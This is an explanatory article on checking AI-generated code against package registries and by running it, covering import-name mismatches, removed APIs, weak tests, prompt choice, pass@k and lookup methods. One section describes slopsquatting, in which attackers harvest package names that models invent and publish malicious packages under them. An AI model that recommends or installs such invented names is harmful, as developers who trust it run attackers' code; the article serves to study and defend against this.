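# Checking AI-generated code against package registries and by running it

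## Packages, registries and what it means for generated code to work

AI coding assistants use large language models to write source code on request. Most of the code they write depends on software that other people have published. For example, a script that sorts photographs will load an image library instead of decoding image files itself. Whether the script works then depends on facts outside it, such as which libraries exist, what each one contains and which version is installed. Checking generated code means comparing it with those facts, then running it to see whether it does what the user wanted.

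A package is a named bundle of code published for others to install. In Python, the word "distribution" means the same thing. Publishers upload packages to a registry, a public index in which each name has one owner. The Python Package Index (PyPI) serves Python and npm serves JavaScript. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put PyPI at about 857,000 names and npm at about 4.2 million. A package manager is a program that fetches a package from the registry, together with any other packages it needs. Python's is pip, and the command `pip install pandas` installs the data library pandas. Projects usually list the packages they require in a manifest, a file such as `requirements.txt` or `package.json`, often with limits on which versions are allowed.

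Installing a package only puts its code on the disk. To use it, a program loads the package with an import statement (`import pandas`) and then calls its functions. A library's API (application programming interface) is the set of functions, classes and arguments it offers to other code. APIs change between versions, so a call written for one version may fail in another.

### One name to install, another to import

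A package's import name can differ from its name on the registry. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package*, most Python packages provide a single import name that matches the package name, but PyPI does not enforce this convention. For example, the image library Pillow began as a fork (an independent continuation) of an older library called PIL, and it kept the import name `PIL` so that existing programs would keep working. The names also differ when the package name contains a hyphen, because a hyphen is a minus sign in Python code.

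Package names and import names also don't match one to one. The package attrs provides two import names, `attrs` and `attr`, while four packages on PyPI all provide `cv2`, the import name of the computer vision library OpenCV. OpenCV's developers recommend `opencv-python` to most users and tell everyone to install exactly one of the four. The line `import cv2` therefore doesn't determine which package to install. In *We Have a Package for You!*, the first large study of invented package names, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) concluded that nobody can tell for certain from a piece of code alone which packages it needs.

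JavaScript has less of this problem because its usual runtime, Node.js, looks for an imported package in a folder with the package's name. But the web framework Ember ships modules such as `@ember/service` inside its main package, and Churilov found that models named such modules as packages to install.

### A short program with three faults

Suppose a user asks for a function that takes a list of image files and returns a table of their average brightness, with the brightest image first. An assistant might reply with this:

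```python
import cv2
import pandas as pd
import made_up_package

def brightness_table(paths):
    table = pd.DataFrame(columns=["file", "brightness"])
    for path in paths:
        image = cv2.imread(path, cv2.IMREAD_GRAYSCALE)
        row = {"file": path, "brightness": image.mean()}
        table = table.append(row, ignore_index=True)
    return table.sort_values("brightness")
```

The first line is correct, although it looks odd to anyone who knows the library as OpenCV. The third line is incorrect because `made_up_package` stands for any name that a model might generate but that nobody has published.

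The call to `append` is a subtler case because the model used a method that once existed. In pandas, `append` returned a copy of a DataFrame, the library's table type, with new rows at the end. pandas still documented the method in version 1.5, with a note that it had been marked for removal since 1.4.0. The developers then removed it, and pandas' *What’s new in 2.0.0* (2023) directs users to the `concat` function. Since pandas' *What’s new in 3.0.0* (2026) dates that release to 21 January 2026, a fresh install without a version limit should not include `append`.

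The last fault is in the last line. `sort_values` sorts from low to high by default, so the function returns the darkest image first. Python raises no error because the line is valid code.

### Five questions

Five questions, in this order, separate the ways in which such a program can fail.

| Question | `import cv2` (correct) | `import made_up_package` | `table.append(...)` | `sort_values(...)` |
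|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the package exist? | Real, but a lookup of "cv2" may fail | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Does it install? | Yes, as `opencv-python` | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Does the called function exist in that version? | Yes | No library to inspect | Caught under pandas 2.0 or later | Missed |
| Does the code run? | Yes, once OpenCV is installed | Caught | Caught if an image reaches the line | Missed |
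| Is the result right? | Yes | Program has already stopped | Program has already stopped | Caught if the test has two unlike images |

Whether a package exists is the easiest question to answer. A script requests the name from the registry, which returns status code 200 if the project exists and 404 if it doesn't. For `made_up_package` the registry returns 404, and a checker correctly marks the name as invented. But an import name can differ from the name of the package that provides it. In an older thread on Python's discussion forum, *I can't install cv2 with pip. Why?*, users explained that PyPI had no package called `cv2` and that the import comes with `opencv-python`. A checker that looked up import names unchanged would have marked a correct import of `cv2` as invented.

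A 200 response can also mislead, because it shows only that someone has registered the name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a detector that also weighs a package's metadata, such as its author and release history. It raised 179 flags on package names in the output of coding models, flagging some names more than once, and in about half of those cases the name existed on PyPI. The existing names included `pil` and `skimage`, lookalikes of Pillow and scikit-image. It matters whether such a name comes from an import or an install command, because `import skimage` is the right way to load scikit-image, while `pip install skimage` requests a different project. Churilov's rule makes the same distinction. It does not count an import name as invented if the name belongs to a real package, but it still treats a name as suspect if a model has given it as an install target even once, because pip will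 fetch whatever is registered under that exact name.

Installation is a stricter test than checking that a package exists. An existing package may have no build for the user's operating system or Python version, or it may require a version of another package that conflicts with the rest of the project. A failed install doesn't prove that the name is invented. pip reports "No matching distribution found" for a name that PyPI lacks and, according to OpenCV's troubleshooting notes, for a Python version without a suitable build. For the program above, installation reveals no new faults, but it determines the version of pandas, which the third question depends on.

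The line works only if the manifest limits pandas to versions below 2.0, where `append` still exists. A definition of an API hallucination therefore has to mention the installed version. It is a call to a function, attribute or argument that the installed version of a real library does not have. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, similarly define hallucinations as code that would work if the imagined functions or arguments existed. They link hallucinations to four Python errors. `ModuleNotFoundError` points to a missing library, `ImportError` or `AttributeError` to a missing function, and `TypeError` to wrong arguments or data types. They also stress that many errors, such as syntax errors, are not hallucinations. The wrong sort order also falls outside the definition, because `sort_values` exists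 and accepts the argument the program gives it.

Running the code is easy to do badly. Python stops at the first error, so on a machine with OpenCV and pandas installed, the program halts at `import made_up_package` and the two faults further down stay hidden. On a machine with neither, it halts two lines earlier, at the correct `import cv2`, with the same kind of error that an invented package produces. If the third line is deleted, the file runs without error on the first machine, because it only defines a function and Python does not execute the body until something calls it. Calling the function with an empty list also succeeds, since the loop never starts. Only a call with at least one readable image reaches `append` and produces the message reproduced in Built In's *How to Fix AttributeError*: `'DataFrame' object has no attribute 'append'`. If the image path is wrong, the program also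 stops with an `AttributeError`, but this time because `imread` returned `None`, which has no `mean` attribute. The person who set up the run caused that error, but a tally of error types would count it against the model.

Once `concat` has replaced `append`, the program runs to the end, but the answer is still wrong. To detect the error, someone has to write a test, a small program that calls the function on known input and compares the output with the expected answer. A test that uses one black image and one white image, and expects the white one first, exposes the error. If the test uses only one image, the faulty function passes, because a table with one row is in order whichever way it is sorted. Weak tests like this are common enough to distort published scores.

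### False alarms and false passes

Each of these checks is a grader, an automatic procedure that marks code as right or wrong. A grader raises a false alarm when it marks correct code or a real package name as wrong, as a naive lookup does with `cv2`. It gives a false pass when it marks wrong code or a bad package name as right, as a test with a single image does with the brightness function.

Researchers often use "false positive" for different errors in registry studies and test studies. A registry check looks for invented names, so a false positive is a real package flagged as invented. Churilov uses the term this way for names whose packages already existed when the model wrote them. In test studies, a positive is a pass. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) defines the false-positive rate as the fraction of incorrect solutions that pass all tests, and in *Precise Debugging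 Benchmark* (2026) a false positive is an incorrect patch that passes the tests. False positives therefore make a model look worse than it is in a registry study and better than it is in a test study.

Even two studies of tests may not be comparable, because their rates can have different denominators. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports a rate of 1.85%, which is 4 wrong patches among the 216 that had passed the tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* divides by the number of incorrect solutions instead. If 10 of 100 programs are wrong, and 2 of those pass the tests along with all 90 correct programs, the first method gives a rate of 2 out of 92, or about 2%, and the second gives 2 out of 10, or 20%. The terms "false alarm" and "false pass" make clear which kind of error is meant, but a rate still needs its denominator stated.

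### When an invented name becomes an attack

A package hallucination is a package name that did not exist in the registry when a model produced it. The timing matters because someone may register the name later. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and Churilov notes that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. In the attack that Spracklen and colleagues describe, the attacker gives ordinary coding requests to the same models that developers use, collects the invented names, and publishes malicious packages under them. A developer who later receives the same suggestion and installs the package runs the attacker's code, since installation alone can execute the publisher's code. The attack depends on models repeating invented names, which they often do when they get the same request again.

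An invented package name can do more damage once someone registers it. While the name is free, the developer gets an error message and loses a few minutes. After someone registers it, the installation succeeds, and the name also passes a check that only tests whether the package exists. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) gives a possible example. Among 1,734 code snippets, a detector that considered metadata flagged 10 that a registry-only detector let through. All 10 were traced to two packages, each with an empty author field and registered within the 180 days before the researchers assembled the snippets. This profile is suspicious but doesn't prove malice. Churilov reports one clearer case, in which somebody registered an invented name with malware after the models had produced it, and npm then removed the package. It is unknown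 whether that person got the name from a language model.

Slopsquatting is the practice of registering package names that models are known to invent, usually for malicious packages. The word joins "slop", slang for careless AI output, to "typosquatting", the practice of registering misspellings of popular package names. Andrew Nesbitt, who writes about package managers, traces it to an April 2025 conversation with Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, who suggested the word. Nesbitt posted it on Mastodon, and by 12 April the blogger Simon Willison (2025) had quoted the post, which called slopsquatting "the AI brother of typosquatting". Nesbitt credits the security researcher Bar Lanyado with documenting the attack in 2023. The April conversation had been about the registries' logs of 404 responses, which record attempts to install missing packages. These logs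 could help a registry spot invented names early, but they would be just as useful to an attacker, and Nesbitt has since heard people call them "toxic waste".

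## Choosing the prompts and the assistant's settings

An evaluation can find only the errors that its prompts give an assistant a chance to make. If pandas and NumPy are enough for every task, the assistant has little reason to invent a package, and a clean result does not show what it would do with a rarer request. The choice of prompts can matter more than the choice of model. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave the same 270 requests to 17 models. The request accounted for 34% of the variance in outcomes and the model for 15%.

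Researchers take prompts mainly from developers' questions, descriptions of existing packages, benchmark tasks that come with tests, and requests that name an obscure or nonexistent library.

### Developers' questions and package descriptions

Prompts taken from developers' own questions are the closest to real use. Churilov reused 20,163 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, which Spracklen and colleagues had published along with 19,806 questions written by a language model. The Stack Overflow questions can be used to estimate how often a model invents packages when people ask similar questions, but the estimate may be too low for recent models, because the questions have been public since January 2025 and may have entered the training data. Churilov did not write new questions to check this. Stack Overflow questions also tend to concern one self-contained problem, while a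 user of a coding assistant may want changes across a whole project.

Prompts written from package descriptions cover a registry more evenly. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) took the 1,000 most popular packages in each of four registries, for Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust, and used GPT-4o-mini to turn each description into a coding request. Every request therefore has at least one real answer, the package it came from, so an evaluator can check whether the assistant names a useful package as well as a real one. The check for usefulness is needed because a model that names no packages has a hallucination rate of zero.

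Djire and colleagues acknowledge that nobody compared these requests with what developers type. Their main experiment also asked for a bare list of packages instead of code, which may push a model to name packages for tasks that need none. In Churilov's data, all five models invented more package names in response to model-written prompts than to Stack Overflow questions. Churilov concludes that the rates of invented names on curated questions are lower bounds for everyday use, but this holds only if everyday requests are at least as unusual as the curated questions, which Churilov did not measure. Synthesised prompts are better suited to comparing models, languages or defences under equal conditions than to estimating how often users encounter an invented package.

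### Benchmark tasks with tests

Some benchmarks consist of tasks that require libraries and come with tests. Miranda-Pena and colleagues used three for Python. DS-1000 has 1,000 problems but only 7 libraries, ODEX has 945 problems and 79 libraries, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 problems and 139 libraries. A good score is evidence that the model correctly uses the libraries in the benchmark, so a DS-1000 score applies to only a few libraries. Models may also have memorised answers to public benchmarks.

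Tasks like these rarely lead models to invent packages. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui ran 189 BigCodeBench prompts through six models for *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*. None of the 1,134 resulting programs imported an invented package. The only imported names missing from PyPI were `cv2` and `dateutil`, which are the correct import names of real packages. To get invented imports for testing their detector, the researchers added 100 prompts that name niche or made-up libraries, such as a request for clustering code that uses a particular little-known library. Of the 600 resulting programs, 244 (41%) imported a package missing from PyPI, ranging from 24 to 51 of the 100 programs from each model.

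Pooling the two sets gives a rate of 14%, but that figure depends on the ratio of the 189 ordinary BigCodeBench prompts, where the rate was zero, to the 100 niche prompts, where it was 41%. The true rate on ordinary prompts may also be above zero, since a model that invents a package in 1% of such tasks has about a 15% chance of completing 189 of them without inventing any.

Two of the library names in the niche prompts belonged to real packages on PyPI. An evaluator who puts a supposedly nonexistent name in a prompt should therefore look it up on the day of the test.

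Models may invent functions even on a benchmark where they invent no packages. On the three Python benchmarks, Miranda-Pena and colleagues found nonexistent library features in 8.1% to 40% of responses, although the models they tested were older or smaller, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma. BigCodeBench is therefore a reasonable choice for studying API calls but a poor one for studying package names.

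### Requests for things that do not exist

Dasu and colleagues tested whether a model notices when it cannot do what the user asks. They wrote 270 requests by hand, covering six programming languages, each with a memo explaining the problem. Some requests are impossible in theory, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly while using a fixed amount of memory. Others name a plausible package, header file or compiler option that does not exist. The rest include misspelled package names, libraries from the wrong language and altered textbook problems. A model can often answer these well by making a correction. To catch models that refuse everything, they added 91 solvable controls, each a small edit of one of the 270 requests.

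Their definition of a code hallucination covers any code that relies on something nonexistent or impossible. This includes false claims in comments as well as nonexistent packages and APIs. To tell a hallucination from an ordinary bug, they ask whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without replacing what it relies on. A debugger could correct a wrong loop limit but would have to remove an import of a nonexistent module.

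The taxonomy then labels each hallucination in three respects:

- **The kind of truth it contradicts.** A theorem holds permanently, whereas someone could publish a missing package tomorrow.
- **The stage at which tools would catch it.** Code may fail to parse, or it may parse and then fail when it installs, imports or calls something. It may also run normally while its comments or explanation are false. This last group made up 43% of all hallucinations, and a registry lookup cannot detect it.
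- **The model's behaviour.** In 66% of cases the model wrote the code with no caveat. In 19% it warned the user and then wrote the code anyway. It quietly solved a different task in 13%, and in the remaining 1.5% it produced no usable answer.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses using the memo. A response that supplied the impossible code counted as a hallucination, even if it gave a warning first. Correcting a misspelled package name counted as a correct answer. The grader agreed with one researcher's hand labels on 94% of 138 responses. It marked three hallucinations as refusals and five correct answers as hallucinations. The agreement rate may be slightly too high, because the researchers re-examined every disagreement before settling the human labels.

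Across all models, 54% of responses to the 270 requests were hallucinations and 31% were refusals. The hallucination rate ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. Only one of the 1,547 responses to the controls was a wrongful refusal. One prompt mentioned a deadline and asked for a specific npm package to load environment variables from a file. That package does not exist, yet 16 of the 17 models wrote code for it. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, gave an install command, configuration options and a security tip.

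Requests phrased as examples for internal documentation also led to hallucinations more often (64% of the time) than requests phrased as coming from someone learning the language (43%). But each request appeared in only one wording, so part of the gap may come from what was requested rather than how it was worded.

Djire and colleagues also planted names, using ones that language models had invented earlier. The rate of invented packages, averaged over the four languages, rose by 20.6 to 58.1 percentage points, depending on the model.

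Planted names test what happens when a user already has a wrong name, perhaps from an old tutorial or another assistant. The results don't show how often users have a wrong name, or which names a model would invent unprompted, which a slopsquatter needs to know. Since all 17 models in *Refusing the Impossible* have downloadable weights, the 54% should not be assumed to hold for closed models.

### Model version, temperature and reasoning effort

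A model name may be an alias that the provider points to different versions over time. Churilov requested DeepSeek V3.2 through such an alias, but response metadata from the same period listed a different model, `deepseek-v4-flash`. Saving the identifier returned with each response is therefore safer than saving the one in the request. For downloadable models, the numerical precision of the weights is also worth recording. Dasu and colleagues ran their twelve smaller models with weights compressed to 4 bits and the five larger ones at full precision, so their comparison of small and large models doesn't separate the effect of size from that of compression.

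Temperature controls how random each step of the model's output is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely continuation. Among studies of generated code, Dasu and colleagues used 0 for all but one model, Hillah and colleagues used 0.2, and Miranda-Pena and colleagues used 1 for models behind an API. In the tests by Djire and colleagues, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 reduced the average rate of invented packages from 29.7% to 25.6%. But for two of the eight models, each of the four languages has the same published rate at both settings. That would be an odd coincidence, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

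Evaluators can't set the temperature on many newer models. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers' models, states that temperature no longer affects Claude Opus 4.7. A script can set the temperature to 0, receive no error and still get the default behaviour. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings. An accurate record lists such settings as "not adjustable".

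Reasoning effort governs how much a model works through a problem before it answers. An example in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide shows the developer setting it in the request. Until 22 June 2026, the intermediary OpenRouter ignored its own effort setting for Claude models. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at minimal effort to save money, and the model declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of prompts. Because those responses contain no package names, the model had the highest rate of the five per package mention but the lowest per response. Earlier versions of the study partly attributed Claude Haiku 4.5's good result to extended thinking, but Churilov withdrew that explanation after finding that the code had never turned it on.

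A limit on output length can also change the result. MiniMax-M3 reached its limit of 16,384 tokens (the word fragments models read and write) without giving an answer on 28 of 361 prompts. When Dasu and colleagues raised the limit to 131,072, the model finished 23 of the 28.

### Bare models and agents

A bare model answers from its training and the prompt. A coding agent is a program that lets a model search the web, read documentation, install packages or run code before it answers. A score measured on one therefore can't be used as a score for the other.

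Giving models registry data doesn't always help. Djire and colleagues used a simple form of lookup, adding information about retrieved packages to each prompt. The rate of invented packages fell by an average of 10.7 percentage points for Python, 23.4 for Ruby and 24.9 for Rust, but rose by 12.7 points for JavaScript, where seven of the eight models got worse. The researchers suspect that the npm index or their retrieval configuration caused the increase.

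Park's *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report from the security company Trend Micro, compared agents with bare models. Park ran 100 web-development tasks on bare models, then gave the ten tasks with the most invented package names to the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and to the code editor Cursor with live documentation and web search. The agents invented about half as many names as the bare models, and Cursor invented fewer still, though some remained. Choosing the worst tasks probably exaggerates the gain, because some of them ranked worst by chance, and the bare models would probably have done better on a second attempt too. The report's example of an invented name, `opentelemetry`, is also the import name of a real package, `opentelemetry-api`, which suggests that the counts include false alarms.

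*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) found that models asked to fetch recent popular code repositories named the wrong owner for 92% of them, and that the errors carried over to commercial coding assistants. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) proposes using data from real projects, by recording which packages agents add, remove or update in the manifests of their proposed code changes. This would avoid artificial prompts, but it would miss any invented package name that the agent corrected before submitting its change.

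A test of an agent should log every command as well as the final code. An agent may try to install an invented package, see the error and choose another. The final code would not show the failed install command, which would be dangerous once someone registered the name. The record should also state whether the agent could search the web, query a registry or execute code, and how often it could retry. For example, the agent in *Names Can Hurt* responds to a suspicious package by asking again at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2, then hands the task to a fallback model, so its score reflects that whole procedure.

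### How many samples to draw

Because most settings leave some randomness, the same prompt can produce working code once and broken code the next time. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. An evaluator draws n samples for a task, with n at least as large as k, and counts the c samples that pass. The estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

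where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain only failures. Suppose 3 of 10 samples pass. For k = 1, the estimate is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 possible groups, of which 21 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all tasks.

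Estimating pass@5 from the observed 30% success rate as 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83, treats that rate as exact. For any k above 1, this method underestimates pass@k on average.

A pass@5 of 0.92 is useful only to someone who can recognise a correct answer among five, for instance by running tests. For a user who accepts the first answer, the relevant figure is the pass@1 of 0.30. The same formula can measure risk if c counts the samples that contain an invented package. If 3 of 10 samples do, a developer who asks five times has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one. The calculation isn't useful at temperature 0, because repeated samples are nearly or completely identical.

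Adding prompts makes an estimate of the average rate over many tasks more precise than adding the same number of samples on existing prompts. For example, suppose a model never fails on half of all prompts and fails 60% of the time on the other half, for an average of 30%. With 1,000 prompts and one sample each, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is about 1.4 percentage points. With 100 prompts and ten samples each, the number of responses is the same, but the standard error is about 3.2 points because the result depends more on which prompts the evaluator picked.

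Churilov drew one sample for each of almost 40,000 prompts per model, but one sample cannot show whether a model would invent the same package name again. A workable compromise is to run every prompt once and draw ten samples for each prompt in a random subset. Resampling only the prompts that failed the first time would make the model look more error-prone than it is.

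## Extracting package names and looking them up in a registry

A registry lookup takes one package name at a time, but an assistant's response usually mixes prose, code and shell commands. A checker therefore has to extract candidate names first, then check whether each one existed when the model wrote it. Extraction errors are easy to miss because a fragment of a file path returns the same 404 as an invented package.

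### Finding names in the response

Package names appear in install commands, manifests and import statements. A regular expression (a text pattern) can find install commands such as `pip install pandas`, but it works badly for imports, because the word "import" also occurs in comments and in text that the program prints. A parser avoids this problem by turning the code into a syntax tree, in which each import statement is a separate node. Churilov used the built-in `ast` module for Python and tree-sitter, a parser for many languages, for JavaScript. The procedure below takes the same approach and adds manifests:

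```text
for each response:
    installs = names in "pip install" and "npm install" commands
               and in manifests
    imports  = names in the import nodes of the syntax tree

    shorten each Python import to the part before the first dot
    shorten each JavaScript import to "name" or "@scope/name"

    drop relative paths, path aliases and template placeholders
    drop standard-library and built-in modules
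    drop names that the registry would refuse

    save each name with its source, "install" or "import"
```

The shortening step is needed because an import can name just one part of a package. For example, `import matplotlib.pyplot` loads part of matplotlib, and `lodash/fp` is part of the npm package lodash. But not every JavaScript name can be cut at the first slash, because some npm packages have a scope, a prefix that groups one owner's packages. Cutting `@babel/core` at the slash would leave `@babel`, which is not a package.

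Path aliases are short names for a project's own folders. Many JavaScript projects use the alias `@/components`, which looks much like a scoped package name, for a folder of interface parts. In Python, `import helpers` may load a file from the same project, so a checker with access to the whole project should also drop the project's own module names.

Standard-library modules come with the language and need no package. Churilov combined the module lists of Python 3.10 to 3.13, and did the same for three versions of Node.js. A list from the newest version alone would omit modules that had been removed, such as `distutils`, which Python 3.12 dropped. A program that imports `distutils` has a version problem, not an invented package.

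Registries don't allow some names, such as those with spaces or line breaks. Churilov dropped these names, which makes sense in a study of slopsquatting, since nobody can register them. But a study of whether responses work should count an install command with such a name as a failure.

Extraction also misses names. Churilov's script took only the first argument after `pip install`, so it would overlook the second package in `pip install pandas made-up-package` unless the code also imported it. It also skipped requirements files and the commands of other package managers, such as uv, Poetry, Yarn and pnpm. These omissions can lower the measured share of responses with at least one invented package, but can't raise it. The measured share of all package mentions that are invented could be too low or too high, depending on how many of the missed names are real.

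Extracting package names from a syntax tree works only if the code parses. In the corpus that Hillah and colleagues built for *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, at least 91.7% of each model's snippets parsed. If a script records "no packages" for the rest, a model that writes broken code looks safer than it is, so the script should count unparseable responses separately. Parsing also misses packages whose names the program builds at runtime.

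### Three ways to avoid relying on imports

A correctly extracted import does not determine a package, and shortening it to its top-level name makes this worse. For example, `from google.cloud import storage` becomes `google`, but the package it needs is `google-cloud-storage`, one of many that share the `google` prefix. PyPI also has an unrelated package called `google`, so the lookup returns 200 both for this correct import and for `from google.cloud import made_up_service`.

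Spracklen and colleagues decided not to use import statements at all and collected package names in three other ways.

The researchers first searched the responses for `pip install` and `npm install` commands. These are the best evidence about security because a user may paste them straight into a terminal. But the researchers had not asked for install commands, and only 7% of responses contained one. Models may be more likely to add a command when a package is unusual, so these responses may not represent the other 93%.

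They then gave each code sample back to the model that had written it and asked which packages the code required. This imitates a user who runs the code, gets an error about a missing module and asks the assistant what to install. The result therefore depends on the model's second answer as well as its code. If the code correctly imports `cv2` but the model lists "cv2" instead of `opencv-python`, a lookup records an invented package. The lookup can also miss an invented import if the model leaves it out of its list.

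In the third method, the researchers repeated the original task and asked the model which packages would be useful for it, without examining the code. This measures the model's recommendations. A model might recommend an invented package and then write code that never uses it.

The wording of both questions encouraged models to name something. When asked about existing code, the model had to begin its reply with a package name, even if the code used only the standard library, and could answer "None" only if there was no code. The question about the task did not include "None" as an option. Replies were also limited to 64 tokens, so a long list could end in half a name, which would count as invented in a lookup unless the script discarded it.

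Most of the data came from these two questions. Only 1,381 of the 76,313 Python package names counted for GPT-4 Turbo came from install commands, so the published rates mainly reflect how models answer questions about packages. Churilov instead took names from imports and install commands, so a comparison of the two studies' rates reflects changes in both models and method.

### Mapping import names to packages

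A checker that uses imports must map each import name to a package name, such as `yaml` to PyYAML. The simplest rule is to assume that the names match. Tweag (2023), the company behind the dependency checker FawltyDeps, calls this the identity mapping and lists cases where it fails. For example, the package `scikit-learn` provides `sklearn`, and `setuptools` provides `pkg_resources` along with other import names.

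The function `packages_distributions()` in Python's standard library lists the import names of installed packages. It is reliable for a known environment but a poor way to investigate unknown names, because the checker would have to install each suspect package first.

Most checkers therefore use a table that maps import names to package names. Hillah and colleagues wrote one with 15 entries, which covered the mismatches they met on ordinary benchmark tasks. Churilov used the table of about 1,157 import names from pipreqs, a tool that generates a requirements file from a project's imports. Accepting these names was the largest single correction to the study's earlier results. The table lacks rarer mismatches, so the remaining count still includes some false alarms, which Churilov reports are mostly among names that few models produced.

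The mapping tool pyimport2pkg returns `opencv-python` and alternatives for `cv2`, according to its PyPI page. A checker that only tests whether an import is invented can accept it if any of the candidates exists in the registry, but this doesn't determine which one to install.

Python's packaging standards have changed to address this. *PEP 794* (Cannon, 2025) proposed recording a package's import names in its metadata. The proposal was approved in September 2025 and became part of version 2.5 of the metadata format. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Core metadata specifications* now define two fields for these names. `Import-Name` lists names that only this package provides, such as `PIL` for Pillow. `Import-Namespace` lists prefixes that several packages share, such as `google`.

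Python metadata can now record import names, but a checker may not find them. Both fields are optional, and releases published before the change don't have them. PyPI at first rejected uploads that used metadata version 2.5, and each Python build tool has to add support separately. In February 2026, a developer proposed adding the fields to one of these tools, Hatch, in an unfinished draft (edgarrmondragon, 2026).

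If the field is missing, the Python Packaging User Guide allows tools to guess the import name by converting the package name to lower case and replacing hyphens with underscores. A participant in the forum discussion of *PEP 794* pointed out that this guess fails for `flufl.enum`. Normalisation turns the dot into a hyphen and then an underscore, which gives `flufl_enum`, a name the package does not provide.

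The new field lists the import names that `opencv-python` provides, but a checker starts from `cv2` and needs to find the package. Looking up packages by import name would require an index built from every package's metadata. Even then, publishers fill in the field themselves, so a squatter could also claim `cv2`. For now, the field is most useful for confirming an entry in a table.

### Saved lists and live queries

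The simplest lookup compares each name with a saved list of everything in the registry. It is fast and repeatable, and it sends no invented names to the registry, whose logs of failed requests could help an attacker. However, the list can be out of date. Spracklen and colleagues used lists from 10 January 2024 but selected their models from a leaderboard dated 20 January, so any package published between the lists and the generated code would have counted as invented. Their results are not a strict lower bound, because new packages and import names given as package names both push the count up. The researchers call the results a lower bound because the lists might already contain malicious packages registered under invented names, which would push the count down.

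PyPI treats `Flask_SQLAlchemy` and `flask-sqlalchemy` as the same package, so a checker has to normalise names before comparing them. It converts each name to lower case and replaces each run of hyphens, underscores and dots with one hyphen. The same rule would cause errors on npm, where some older packages have capital letters in their names and punctuation can distinguish one package from another.

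In the latest version of the study, Churilov replaced saved lists with live queries. The following pseudocode describes a similar procedure for one name:

```text
function check(name, source, generation_time):
    if source is "import" only and the table has an entry for name:
        name = the package in the table
    normalise name by the registry's own rules

    query two endpoints now
    query both again at least 12 hours later

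    if all four answers are 404:     return "absent"
    if any answer is not 200:        return "unknown"

    created = date on which the package first appeared
    if created is missing, or too close to generation_time to tell:
        return "unknown"
    if created is later than generation_time:
        return "invented, registered later"
    return "existed"
```

An endpoint is an address at which a service answers one kind of request. For PyPI, Churilov used the JSON API, which returns a package's metadata, and the Simple API, which pip uses to find files. For npm, Churilov used the registry itself and deps.dev, a separate service that collects package data. Churilov counted any result other than a 200 or a 404 as unknown, including timeouts, server errors and refusals because of too many requests. A name also counted as unknown if the two endpoints disagreed.

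The second endpoint and the second round protect against temporary faults, such as an outdated copy on one server. They protect less against errors in the registry's own records, especially on PyPI, where both endpoints belong to the same service. Churilov sent 14,821 requests over the two rounds, at no more than one per second to each host, and received no server errors or refusals. Churilov also saved a timestamp, the status code and a fingerprint of each response so that others can audit the result.

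Churilov had to compare dates because the models wrote their code in April 2026 and the lookups took place in November, by which time somebody might have registered an invented name. npm records when a package was created. PyPI does not show this directly, so Churilov used the date of the earliest file still available, which can be too late if the publisher has deleted older files. Some responses came from batch jobs with only a start and an end time. If a package appeared between those times, Churilov marked the name as unknown.

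A late lookup can also make a real package look invented. If a PyPI package existed in April and its owner deleted it in August, both endpoints return 404 in November. The best protection is to download the full list of package names on the day the models write the code, and to use live queries only for details such as creation dates.

In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) count a package name as hallucinated if nobody has registered it or if the package first appeared after the model's training cutoff. When the cutoff is unknown, they use the date 90 days before the model's release. They argue that a model cannot have learned about a package that did not yet exist, so a match must be a coincidence or the work of a squatter. This rule is reasonable for a model without web search, but it would be wrong for an agent that can search the web, read about a new package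 and recommend it correctly.

### What to do when a lookup fails

When Hillah and colleagues labelled their data, they assumed that a package was real if the registry returned an error other than 404. They call this conservative. It avoids labelling real packages as invented, but it also lowers the measured rate of invented names.

For example, suppose 10 of 100 names are invented and 20 lookups fail at random, including 2 for invented names. Counting every name whose lookup failed as real gives a rate of 8 out of 100, or 8%. Excluding those names gives 8 out of 80, or 10%, which is the correct rate. If the failures may not be random, the evaluator can report a range from 8%, if all 20 unchecked names are real, to 28%, if all are invented. A range this wide is a good reason to repeat the failed lookups.

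Lookup failures are often not random. A registry may start refusing requests after the first few thousand, so if the script checks one model's packages at a time, the last model will have most of the errors. If the script counts those errors as real packages, that model would also get the best score.

### Placeholders, unpublished packages and owned scopes

When npm removes malware, it can replace the package with a security placeholder, an empty package that keeps the name occupied. The lookup then returns 200 even though the original software is gone. Churilov found 13 such names among the models' suggestions, all of which were already placeholders before the models ran. Ten more suggested names had belonged to malicious packages on PyPI, where a removed package returns 404 instead. Churilov identified the malicious packages through OSV, a public vulnerability database that also records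 known malware.

Publishers can also withdraw their own packages. Another 15 npm names in the study belonged to packages that had been unpublished. Fourteen of these were gone before the models ran, but the other still existed, so the model had named a real package.

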